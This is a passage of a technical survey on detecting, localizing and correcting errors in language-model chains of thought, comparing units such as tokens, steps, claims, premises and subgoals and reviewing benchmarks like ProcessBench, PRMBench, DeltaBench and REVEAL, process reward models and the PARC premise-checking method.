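# Finding and correcting errors in chain-of-thought reasoning: tokens, steps, claims, dependencies and subgoals compared

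## Units of a reasoning trace and the ways to intervene on them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Many such models write out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, tends to make answers more accurate on arithmetic, logic and other problems with several stages. But the model may miscalculate, overlook a condition or draw a conclusion that does not follow, and the mistake may or may not affect the final answer. Researchers look for such mistakes to repair answers, produce training data and help people oversee models whose work they cannot easily check. The units they examine range from a single word fragment to a long stretch of reasoning with one purpose. The size of the unit affects what a checker can notice and how much correct text a repair discards.

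### How one early mistake spreads

A model writes its trace one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it and feeds the longer text back in. The probability of a whole output y after a prompt x is therefore a product, as in the formula that *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) gives:

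P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor after the first is conditioned on the earlier tokens. A wrong number therefore stays in the text the model uses for every later prediction, and ordinary generation cannot remove it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation. However, the model can write "wait, that is wrong" later and recalculate.

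*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest estimate of the damage from errors in individual steps. The estimate assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself. Its chance of completing t steps without error is then pᵗ, which falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. This chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps if the model is right on 99% of steps, and after about 693 if it is right on 99.9%.

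Both assumptions fail in practice, in opposite directions. Step accuracy does not stay constant, because errors make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running sum. They edited the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the earlier turns contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the planted errors were in the answers from previous turns, which the reasoning models did not refer back to, so the experiment does not show how an error inside a trace affects the reasoning that follows it.

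*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the same effect. If each step would fail with probability q when all earlier steps are correct, and c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps, then step t fails with probability about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q at 1% and c at 0.05, values chosen here for illustration, step 20 fails about 2.5% of the time. The paper does not fit q or c to data, and the failure rate may not rise at all if steps differ in difficulty.

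Models can make follow-on errors that they can identify as false when shown them separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always answered yes or no in the first token, and when that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it, in this case with the false factorization 13 × 745. When shown its own false claims separately in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

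The evidence on self-correction depends on how the experimenters plant the mistake. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's correct closing summary of a competition problem, removed the lines that announce the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared. They then put the result at the start of a new trace. Compared with starting from the unaltered text, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

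In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found much milder effects. They cut the traces of nine reasoning models at five points, disturbed the text there in one of seven ways (such as adding a wrong step, an invented fact or random characters) and let the same model write eight continuations. In most settings, the models reached the right answer at least five times out of eight on nearly every problem. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model was affected most. Recovering from a planted wrong step also lengthened the trace by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models.

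Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole gap. The second study used only problems that every model had already solved, and it planted a single flawed step. Liao and colleagues planted what reads like a finished solution, and a model is probably less likely to abandon a false result when it looks final. Model size also matters. In *TAC-CoT* (2026), two small models benefited less from written reasoning as they had to generate more of the steps themselves, though the decline was smaller for the larger model.

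### The units on one worked trace

A customer buys 3 boxes of 12 pens at $2 a pen, gets 10% off the goods and pays $5 for shipping. The pens cost $72, the discount is $7.20 and the total is $69.80. Suppose that a model writes this instead:

| Step | Text | Earlier steps it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 pens | none | correct |
| 2 | 36 × 2 = 74 | 1 | first error |
| 3 | The discount is 7.40 | 2 | accumulation error |
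| 4 | Shipping is $5 and is not discounted | none | correct |
| 5 | 74 − 7.40 + 5 = 71.60 | 2, 3, 4 | accumulation error |

The wrong token is the 74 in step 2, or only its last digit if the model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits. The later figures 7.40 and 71.60 are wrong too, but only because the model carried the 74 forward. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) instructs GPT-4o to name the tokens that independently make a step wrong and to ignore those whose error comes from earlier text.

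A step is a sentence or short paragraph that makes one move in the reasoning. Nothing in the text marks steps reliably, so each study sets its own rule. von Recum and colleagues split the text at double line breaks, while *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) counts every sentence as a step. Liao and colleagues end a step only at the word "Alternatively", so one step may contain many sentences. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of solutions in which experts marked the first error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found the line breaks so uneven that they had a language model divide the solutions again.

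A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. Step 4 contains two claims: shipping costs $5, and the discount does not apply to it. If the model had written that shipping costs $5 and also gets 10% off, a single verdict on the whole step would hide that the shipping cost is right. Many sentences, such as "Let me add this up", contain no claim, so *When the Chain Breaks* sorts steps by their role before checking them.

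A premise is an earlier statement needed to justify a step, and the link between the two is a dependency. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) require that a step's premises together be enough to check it, and that removing any one of them make the check impossible. The trace can be drawn as a graph without loops, with steps as points and dependencies as arrows. The pen trace has the arrows 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 5 and 4 → 5. Facts from the problem, such as the price of a pen, need no arrow. Step 4 comes after the mistake but does not depend on step 2.

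A block is several consecutive steps that a verifier checks together, such as steps 1 to 3. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether all or part of a trace is correct, and a process reward model is a verifier trained to score each step. A block groups steps only by their position. A subgoal is an intermediate result that the reasoning is meant to produce, usually over several steps. The pen trace has three subgoals: the price of the goods before the discount (steps 1 and 2), the discount (step 3) and the shipping charge (step 4). Step 5 combines them.

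All three subgoals are correct, and the model failed only in carrying out the first. Another trace might apply the 10% discount to both goods and shipping and reach $69.30 with correct arithmetic, in which case the subgoal would be wrong. Sinha and colleagues call choosing subgoals planning and carrying them out execution. In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a model that received the preceding parts of a solution and the next sub-question typically answered the sub-question correctly 80% to 90% of the time. The paper concludes that weak execution does not explain many failures on whole problems. That inference needs care, because if each of five parts independently succeeds 85% of the time, all five succeed only 44% of the time.

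### First errors and accumulation errors

The first error is the earliest step that is wrong in itself, here step 2. An accumulation error is a step that follows correctly from its premises, at least one of which is wrong. Steps 3 and 5 are accumulation errors, since 10% of 74 is 7.40 and 74 − 7.40 + 5 is 71.60. The term comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who call a step that is wrong in itself a native error. A trace can contain more than one native error. For example, if step 5 had given 72.60, it would have added a new error to the one it inherited.

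Studies count accumulation errors by different rules, so the same trace can get different scores. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, marks every step that derives from a mistake as wrong, which would leave two correct steps out of five in the pen trace. Sinha and colleagues measure step accuracy by judging each move regardless of the state it starts from, which would give four out of five. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about audio recordings, counts a step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the reasoning, but not if it only restates the reasoning so far. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the first error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) drops everything after the first wrong step, which in the pen trace would also discard step 4, even though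 it is sound.

Some errors leave the result intact. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts distinguish a proof's first fatal error, which invalidates the proof regardless of what follows, from recoverable errors, which are local defects that don't necessarily invalidate it.

### Detecting, localizing and correcting

Detection means deciding whether a trace contains an error, localization means finding where the error is, and correction means producing a sound trace or the right answer. For the pen trace, a detector only has to reject the solution, a localizer has to name step 2, and a corrector has to reach $69.80. Anyone who knows the right answer can detect the error by comparing answers, but that knowledge is an oracle, a source of the right verdict or location that is unavailable in ordinary use. Comparing answers would also miss a trace whose mistakes cancel out.

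A model that detects an error may still fail to locate it. On Hard2Verify, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.7 out of 100 when judging whole solutions but 70.6 when identifying the first wrong step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 85.7 to 52.5. Correction is also difficult because later steps may depend on the error. Replacing 74 with 72 in step 2 fixes that step but leaves 7.40 and 71.60 unchanged. A full repair must redo every step that the graph connects to the error, here steps 3 and 5, but can leave step 4 as it is.

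### Ways to intervene

The most direct intervention is to replace text. For example, a person or program changes 74 to 72 and lets the model continue from there. Text that comes from outside is called off-policy, while text the model itself generated at that point is on-policy. Off-policy text can reduce accuracy even when it is correct. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, keeping its content, final accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other disturbance they tested. They attribute this to the paraphrases' tendency to omit expressions of doubt such as "wait", which often precede a recovery.

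Deletion removes a step without replacing it. A prompt to re-check leaves the error in place and adds a cue after it. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after disturbances they had inserted into the models' reasoning. When the disturbance was the start of an unrelated train of thought, the share of problems on which the models recovered rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on its position. When the disturbance was a wrong step, the share rose by less than one point, though the models already recovered from most wrong steps without the cue.

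Resampling keeps a prefix of the trace and lets the model write a new continuation. The natural place to cut is just before the first error. In the pen trace, that keeps only step 1, so the model has to rewrite everything after it, including step 4, which was sound. The model may also repeat its mistake, which is a reason to draw several continuations.

Two further interventions act on the network rather than on the written text. One changes the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, did this to verifiers. They collected runs in which a verifier rejected a wrong step and runs in which it accepted the same step, averaged the activations at the paragraph break just before each judgement, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference during later checks made the verifier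 stricter, so it tended to catch more errors but also to reject more correct solutions.

The other way to intervene is to retrain the network, which changes its weights and so affects all later traces. Retraining can be combined with an intervention on text. For example, *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) together with checkpoints at which the model erases or resamples a doubtful segment.

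### Scores

The usual scores for localization require a mixed set of correct and erroneous traces. Accuracy on correct traces is the share for which the verifier reports no error. Accuracy on erroneous traces is the share for which it names the first error, so a verifier that points to step 3 of the pen trace fails. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies a and b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier with 95% accuracy on correct traces and 50% on erroneous ones has an F1, the harmonic mean of the two, of 2 × 0.95 × 0.50 / 1.45, or about 65.5%. The ordinary mean would be 72.5%. Zheng and colleagues report nearly the same result for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on school-level problems, where accuracies of 96.9% and 49.8% give an F1 of 65.8%. The harmonic mean falls much further below the ordinary mean when the two accuracies are far apart. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution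 but located only 7.7% of the errors, which gives an ordinary mean of 53.9% and an F1 of 14.3%.

Pandit and colleagues also report the ordinary mean, which they call balanced accuracy, and the GPT-5 and Gemini figures above use that scale. This F1 differs from the better-known F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three ways a verifier can fail: it accepts a faulty trace, rejects a correct one, or rejects a faulty one at the wrong step. Accuracy on erroneous traces does not distinguish the first failure from the third. A verifier that detects every error but always locates it one step too late therefore gets an F1 of zero, the same as one that accepts every trace.

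## Benchmarks of error finding in steps and sections

Researchers need traces with marked errors to score a verifier. They can ask people to mark the mistakes in model-written traces, or plant mistakes in correct solutions. Either way, what a score means depends partly on how they divide the trace, what they count as an error and whether they keep labelling after the first one.

### Marking the first error

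*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of traces in which a language model made its own logical mistakes. The traces cover five tasks with strict rules: closing brackets in the right order, deducing an arrangement from clues, multistep arithmetic, tracking objects that change places, and sorting words. A verifier has to name the first wrong step. Leading models of 2023 generally struggled, although the rules leave little room for dispute. A small classifier trained on other kinds of data found mistakes better than a prompted large model. Later, von Recum and colleagues gave the tasks to several reasoning models and concluded that such models can identify their own errors. However, the mistakes came from an older model, so the test measures how well a model finds another model's errors.

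Zheng and colleagues used harder problems for ProcessBench. They took 400 solutions to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 1,000 solutions from each of three collections that include competition mathematics (MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divided them into steps, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed during this division. The average solution has five to nine steps, depending on the collection.

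Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or a missing condition. They had the reference solution because they hesitated too much without it. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three gave the same verdict, and discarded the solution if three never agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation.

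Even among the solutions kept in ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 80.1% of the error-free ones. For school arithmetic, the figures were 66.7% and 95.9%. Where the first error occurs is therefore often debatable on hard problems, and ProcessBench contains only the cases that experts could settle.

Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

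### Planting errors of known types

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) started from solutions that people had already judged correct and used GPT-4o to rewrite them with errors of a specified type. It contains 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. A solution has 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are wrong. Unlike ProcessBench, PRMBench also labels the steps after the first error.

Six of the nine categories contain false or unsupported reasoning:

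- statements that contradict established facts;
- steps that contradict other steps;
- rules borrowed from a field where they hold, but which fail here;
- false statements made with great confidence;
- missing conditions or premises;
- statements altered so slightly that they still look right.

Two others contain redundant steps and circular reasoning. The ninth gives several solutions to the same problem, all correct, to test whether a verifier raises false alarms.

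Redundant steps are errors only in a loose sense, since removing them would leave the solution just as correct. Process reward models are bad at detecting them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 78.5 on overconfident false statements but 49.0 on redundancy, on a scale that combines F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for wrong steps and for correct ones. Such a model learns to recognize incorrect steps, so a low redundancy score is weak evidence about its ability to find mistakes.

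On PRMBench, people scored 83.8 overall and the best model, an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8. Volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. Planted errors tend to be easier to spot than the ones models make unprompted, so a model that scores well on PRMBench may not score well on natural traces.

### Labelling long traces by section

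Nine-step solutions are short by the standards of reasoning models. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging 4,418 tokens. Just under half concern mathematics, and the others cover programming, science and general reasoning. Labelling every step would have taken too much work, so the team split each trace at double line breaks and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. A trace has 16 sections on average. Each section roughly follows a subgoal, unlike a block of fixed length.

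DeltaBench's annotators, who had master's or doctoral degrees, recorded whether each section of a reasoning trace contained an error, helped towards the answer, changed strategy or reflected on earlier work. For a section with an error, they also noted the step where the error began and wrote a correction. DeltaBench used automatic checks to pick traces that probably contained errors, so it shows little about how a verifier would treat a trace with no errors.

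The verifier must find every wrong section, and its F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong sections that it flags). If a trace has four wrong sections and a verifier flags three sections, two of them correctly, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is about 57%. ProcessBench defines F1 differently, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

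The best model that He and colleagues tested in early 2025, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 40.8%. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 29.2%. The team had no reliable threshold for process reward models on such long text, so they flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, this rule would flag about 16% of sections regardless of how many contained errors, so it may explain part of the process reward models' lower performance. Reasoning models had no advantage as critics, and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other reasoning models.

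### Separating facts from inferences

A step can fail because it states something false or because it does not follow. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset that labels these two kinds of failure separately. Its main part contains 1,002 answers by three language models to 704 general questions, including yes/no questions that need background knowledge and estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. Annotators first decided whether each of the 3,360 steps was relevant and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They then checked facts against up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judged inferences assuming the stated facts were true.

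In one example, the answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas is bigger. The conclusion is an accumulation error because the figure for Texas is wrong, but REVEAL counts it as logically correct. However, the scheme does not define whether an inference that follows a faulty inference is logically correct.

In REVEAL's main part, 77.3% of answers contained a factual step that the evidence did not fully support, and only 18.5% contained a faulty inference. The first figure overstates the number of false claims. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 19 were false and most of the others were true but needed better evidence or further reasoning to confirm.

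Verifiers, by contrast, were worse at judging inferences than at deciding whether a paragraph supported a step. The best score was 88.4 for support and 77.6 for inferences. The five annotators also found the labels difficult. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. The team moved 18% of the answers to a separate set because too few annotators agreed about at least one step.

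### How a process reward model is trained

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The trainers place a marker after every step and train the model to give, at each marker, the probability r that the step is correct. In the notation of Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, simplified here, the probability that the first error lies at step j is

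P(first error at j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

Training raises this probability for the labeled position. Suppose that an untrained verifier gives the first two steps of the pen trace probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30 of being correct. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. Training would raise the verifier's probability for step 1 and lower it for step 2. Steps 3 to 5 do not appear in the formula, so the model learns nothing from them.

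The first step labels came from human annotators. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K in 2023, with over 800,000 judgements of steps in solutions to MATH problems. Annotators rated each step good, neutral or bad and stopped at the first bad one. Pisano and Navigli (2026) note in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to qualify, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

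Math-Shepherd, a later dataset, replaced the annotators with rollouts. A program cuts the solution after a step, has a model write several continuations and counts how many reach the known answer. If three of eight continuations from step 2 of the pen trace corrected the error and reached $69.80, the wrong step would get an estimate of 3/8. A correct step could get zero if the problem were too hard for the model to finish. The estimate therefore measures how likely one model is to reach the right answer from that step, and computing it still requires knowing that answer. Zheng and colleagues add that a continuation can reach the right answer through wrong steps, which happens often on hard problems.

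Gadetsky and colleagues trained a verifier, uPRM, without step labels or answers. They showed a general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a solution with a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the step with the error. The probabilities that the model assigned to these signs gave a score for that position. The team scored several solutions within one text, so that the earlier ones, with their signs, served as examples for the later ones. The joint score could become very high if every solution had its error marked at the same position, so the team corrected for this. They then used reinforcement learning to train uPRM to propose positions with high joint scores. Once trained, it checks each solution separately. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with about 4.25 hours for a supervised version.

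All of these methods except rollouts concentrate on the first error, yet a model can later notice its mistake. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a verifier that allows for this. It estimates two probabilities at each step: a break probability b, that the step spoils reasoning that was sound so far, and a repair probability c, that the step resolves an earlier error. If g is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

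new g = g × (1 − b) + (1 − g) × c

Suppose g is 0.30 after step 5 of the pen trace, and the model then adds a step that recalculates 36 × 2 as 72 and corrects the total. With b at 0.05 and c at 0.90, g rises to about 0.92. Without the repair term, g would fall to 0.29, although the trace now ends correctly. Because the last value of g depends on every earlier step, the verifier can also learn from traces labelled only for whether the final answer is correct. The team trained it on a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many examples with only this final-answer label.

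### Scores, and what they predict

The alternative to a process reward model is a critic, a general language model prompted to find the first error in a solution. A critic can reason at length before it answers. The table gives average F1 over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Source of its step training | Year of result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollouts | 2024 | 31.5 |
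| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human labels | 2024 | 56.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | human labels and rollouts, with error types added by a model | 2025 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts checked by a model | 2025 | 73.5 |
| uPRM | no labels | 2026 | 48.4 |
| Reasoning State Propagation | human labels and final verdicts | 2026 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | none | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | none | 2024 | 71.5 |
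| o1-mini, prompted | none | 2024 | 87.9 |

o1-mini led by a wide margin, and its score declined only from 93.2 on school arithmetic to 82.4 on Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B, another process reward model, fell from 70.8 to 21.0. However, Zheng and colleagues had chosen its threshold to maximize the score on school arithmetic, which probably exaggerates the fall.

The prompted models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what frontier models can do in 2026. Scores on ProcessBench had little room to improve even then, and some of the remaining 12 points may reflect disputed labels. A year later, GPT-5 still had trouble finding the first error in the harder problems of Hard2Verify.

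The gap between human labels and rollouts also has more than one possible cause, because the PRM800K model in the table started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics and the Math-Shepherd model did not. The comparison for uPRM is cleaner because its baseline is the same 14-billion-parameter model, which averaged about 37 when scoring each solution separately and without the extra training. uPRM's advantage was largest on the two hardest collections, at 13 points each.

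Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, tested whether a more detailed verdict on each step helps. Their PathFinder-PRM-7B first judges whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it conflicts with the question or earlier steps, then scores the step as a whole. It scored 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 67.3 when the two kinds of error shared one label and 64.9 when the model gave all its verdicts in a single pass. Most of the benefit therefore came from judging errors before scoring the step, and separating the two kinds of error added very little.

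Small differences between published scores should be treated with caution, because papers can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Pala and colleagues list Skywork-PRM-7B at 36.2 on PRMBench and cite Song and colleagues, whose own table gives 65.1. The two figures may come from different versions of Song and colleagues' paper.

A verifier that scores better at locating errors is not necessarily more useful. Gadetsky and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answer each problem eight times and used different process reward models to pick one answer. Perfect selection would have given 69.1% accuracy. Math-Shepherd's model reached 60.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 60.6% and uPRM 60.1%, although their ProcessBench scores span 42 points. Gan and colleagues found the same pattern within a single verifier design. Without any step labels, their verifier lost 9.6 points on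 ProcessBench but only 0.2 points at choosing among complete answers.

A verifier can rank finished solutions well enough to choose an answer without locating their errors. Cutting a trace just before its first error requires finding that error, so ProcessBench is the more relevant test for that purpose.

### What the labels leave untested

Labels that stop at the first error cannot show whether a verifier recognizes a later correction. When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, their ProcessBench score fell by only 1.3 points. Their score in beam search, where the verifier repeatedly chooses which partial solutions to continue, fell by 3.3 points. They found few human labels for steps after an error, so they had Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of steps to check the repair estimates, which means the evidence that their verifier recognizes repairs depends on another model's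 judgement.

DeltaBench does cover later sections. Successful corrections seem to be a minority in its traces, since about 67.8% of reflections did not lead to the right answer. The other third still complicates scoring, because a section stays labelled as wrong even if the model corrects the error later. A verifier therefore gets the same credit for flagging a corrected error as for flagging one that made the final answer wrong.

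Each benchmark also fixes its unit in advance. In the DeltaBench paper, He et al. argue that sections suit long traces better than steps do, but they score verifiers only on sections. Their annotators also recorded the step where each error starts, so the data could be used to compare the two units on the same traces. Scores are lower on DeltaBench than on ProcessBench, but this is not evidence against sections, because the two benchmarks differ in their traces, models and scoring.

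REVEAL comes closest to a comparison of units. Jacovi and colleagues had four models judge each answer both as a whole and step by step, then combined the step verdicts into a verdict on the answer. Judging by step raised the score from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM 2, from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3, from 39.4 to 58.1 for Flan-PaLM and from 41.5 to 54.4 for Flan-UL2. The gain came mostly from recognizing more faulty answers. But the step-by-step method also used separate questions about relevance, facts and logic, and many more model calls, so the smaller unit may account for only part of the improvement. The answers also averaged only 3.4 steps, so the result may not carry over to traces of several thousand tokens.

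ProcessBench and PRMBench contain only mathematics, where a checker can usually recalculate a doubtful step. In REVEAL the more common problem was a factual claim without enough support, which recalculation cannot settle. Pisano and Navigli cite work from 2026 in which leading process reward models had trouble outside mathematics, particularly with common-sense reasoning. To widen the training data, they generated almost a million labelled steps from planning puzzles such as stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. A planning program computes the best move from each position, and fixed rules grade every candidate move:

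| Move | Grade |
|---|---|
| impossible | 0 |
| makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| forces a return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| valid but not optimal | 0.75 |
| optimal | 1 |

These grades need neither annotators nor rollouts. Adding the data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved the verifiers trained on them, especially on tasks outside mathematics. However, the wrong moves are random actions that a program put into words, and they may not resemble language models' mistakes.

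## Checking claims against the premises they depend on

A verifier that judges step 5 of the pen trace usually receives the problem and all four earlier steps. In a trace of fifty steps, most of the earlier text is irrelevant to the step under review. This text can distract the verifier, and a mistake in it can make a later step look justified. Several methods therefore show the verifier only the statements a step needs. They differ in how they find those statements and in how they treat a statement that may be false.

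### Steps that cite their premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first asked GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whole solutions to six tasks, using 50 valid and 50 faulty solutions per task. The model accepted 97% of the valid solutions but recognized only 7% of the faulty ones. They suspected that irrelevant statements caused it to miss the mistakes.

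To fix this, they devised a format called Natural Program. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the problem. It then numbers each reasoning step, continuing the same count, and cites the statements it uses. If the pen problem had six numbered facts, step 2 would be statement 8 and would begin "#8 (by #3, #7)", where #3 gives the price of a pen and #7 gives the number of pens. The verifier receives only the step and its cited statements. A solution passes only if all its steps pass.

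With this method, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 85% of valid solutions and recognized 54% of faulty ones. The method changed both the format and the context, so Ling and colleagues also tested the same format with all earlier statements left in. The model then accepted 66% of valid solutions and recognized 48% of faulty ones, so leaving out irrelevant statements helped with both. It helped only when the model was also given a worked example of a check. Without the example, the model recognized 31% of faulty solutions when given only the cited statements.

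Checking each step against only its premises did not help on one task, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together. Each step in that task builds on all the steps before it, so there is little to leave out. The model recognized 6% of the faulty solutions, the same as when it read them whole. The method also fails to catch misreadings of the problem. In one example, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies. The question was about coins, but the model converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the verifier did not flag the mistake.

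Ling and colleagues also discarded solutions that failed the checks before taking a vote among the rest, and final accuracy dropped slightly, partly because a solution can be right while its citations are wrong. One solution subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from March's 0.81 to get April's figure but cited only the statement about the difference. Rejecting it makes sense if the goal is rigorous reasoning, but doing so removes a correct answer from the vote.

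### Recovering premises from an ordinary trace

Natural Program works only if the model writes in the required format. Mukherjee and colleagues removed that requirement by having a model find the premises afterwards. The result is a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC), in which every step comes with the earlier steps it needs. If V(s | P) is 1 when a checker can verify step s from the premises P and 0 when it cannot, the two conditions on a premise set, sufficiency and minimality, are:

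V(s | P) = 1

V(s | P without p) = 0, for every premise p in P

Step 5 of the pen trace needs step 2, because without it the checker cannot tell where the 74 comes from. It does not need step 1, because step 2 already uses its result. A step can be verifiable and still false, as step 2 is. The conditions do not always determine which premises belong in the set, since a capable checker could work out the 7.40 in step 5 from step 2 and the problem, without step 3.

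Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of extracting premises. The aggregative method asks a model to list all the premises of a step at once. The pairwise method, which they call dyadic, asks about each earlier step separately. The pairwise method needs ten questions for the pen trace instead of four, and the number grows with the square of the trace's length. It was also less accurate. On correct GSM8K solutions, pairwise questions lowered GPT-4o's precision (the share of listed premises that were true premises) from 89.4% to 75.3%, though they raised its recall (the share of true premises that it listed) from 93.7% to 99.0%. The model tended to count indirect dependencies as premises, such as listing step 1 as a premise of step 3.

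PARC then checks each step twice. The calculation check sees the step alone and looks for wrong arithmetic or algebra. The logic check sees the problem, the premises and the step. Its prompt instructs the model to assume that the premises are correct and to judge only whether the step follows. Finally, a program traverses the graph and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed both checks but has at least one wrong premise. On the pen trace, the checks should give these results:

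| Step | Premises besides the problem | Calculation check | Logic check | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | passes | passes | correct |
| 2 | 1 | fails | fails | native error |
| 3 | 2 | nothing to calculate | passes | accumulation error |
| 4 | none | nothing to calculate | passes | correct |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | passes | passes | accumulation error |

Mistakes in extracting premises can disrupt this process in two ways. If the model misses that step 3 depends on step 2, the logic check has no source for the 7.40 and may report a new error. Mukherjee and colleagues consider a missing premise worse than an extra one, because the checker can still verify a step when given an extra statement. This is true of the two checks, but an extra premise can cause a mistake in the traversal. If the model listed step 2 as a premise of step 4, the program would mark the sound statement about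 shipping as an accumulation error.

The narrow context also prevents the verifier from detecting contradictions between a step and earlier steps that are not among its premises.

PARC changes the verifier's input but still gives one verdict per step, even when a step contains several claims. Later work compares PARC with checking several steps as one block.

### The PERL experiment

Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on their PERL dataset, which contains 607 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two synthetic collections, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. Llama 3.1 8B generated the solutions, of which 203 reach the right answer and 214 reach a wrong one. The other 190 were correct until GPT-4o inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to match.

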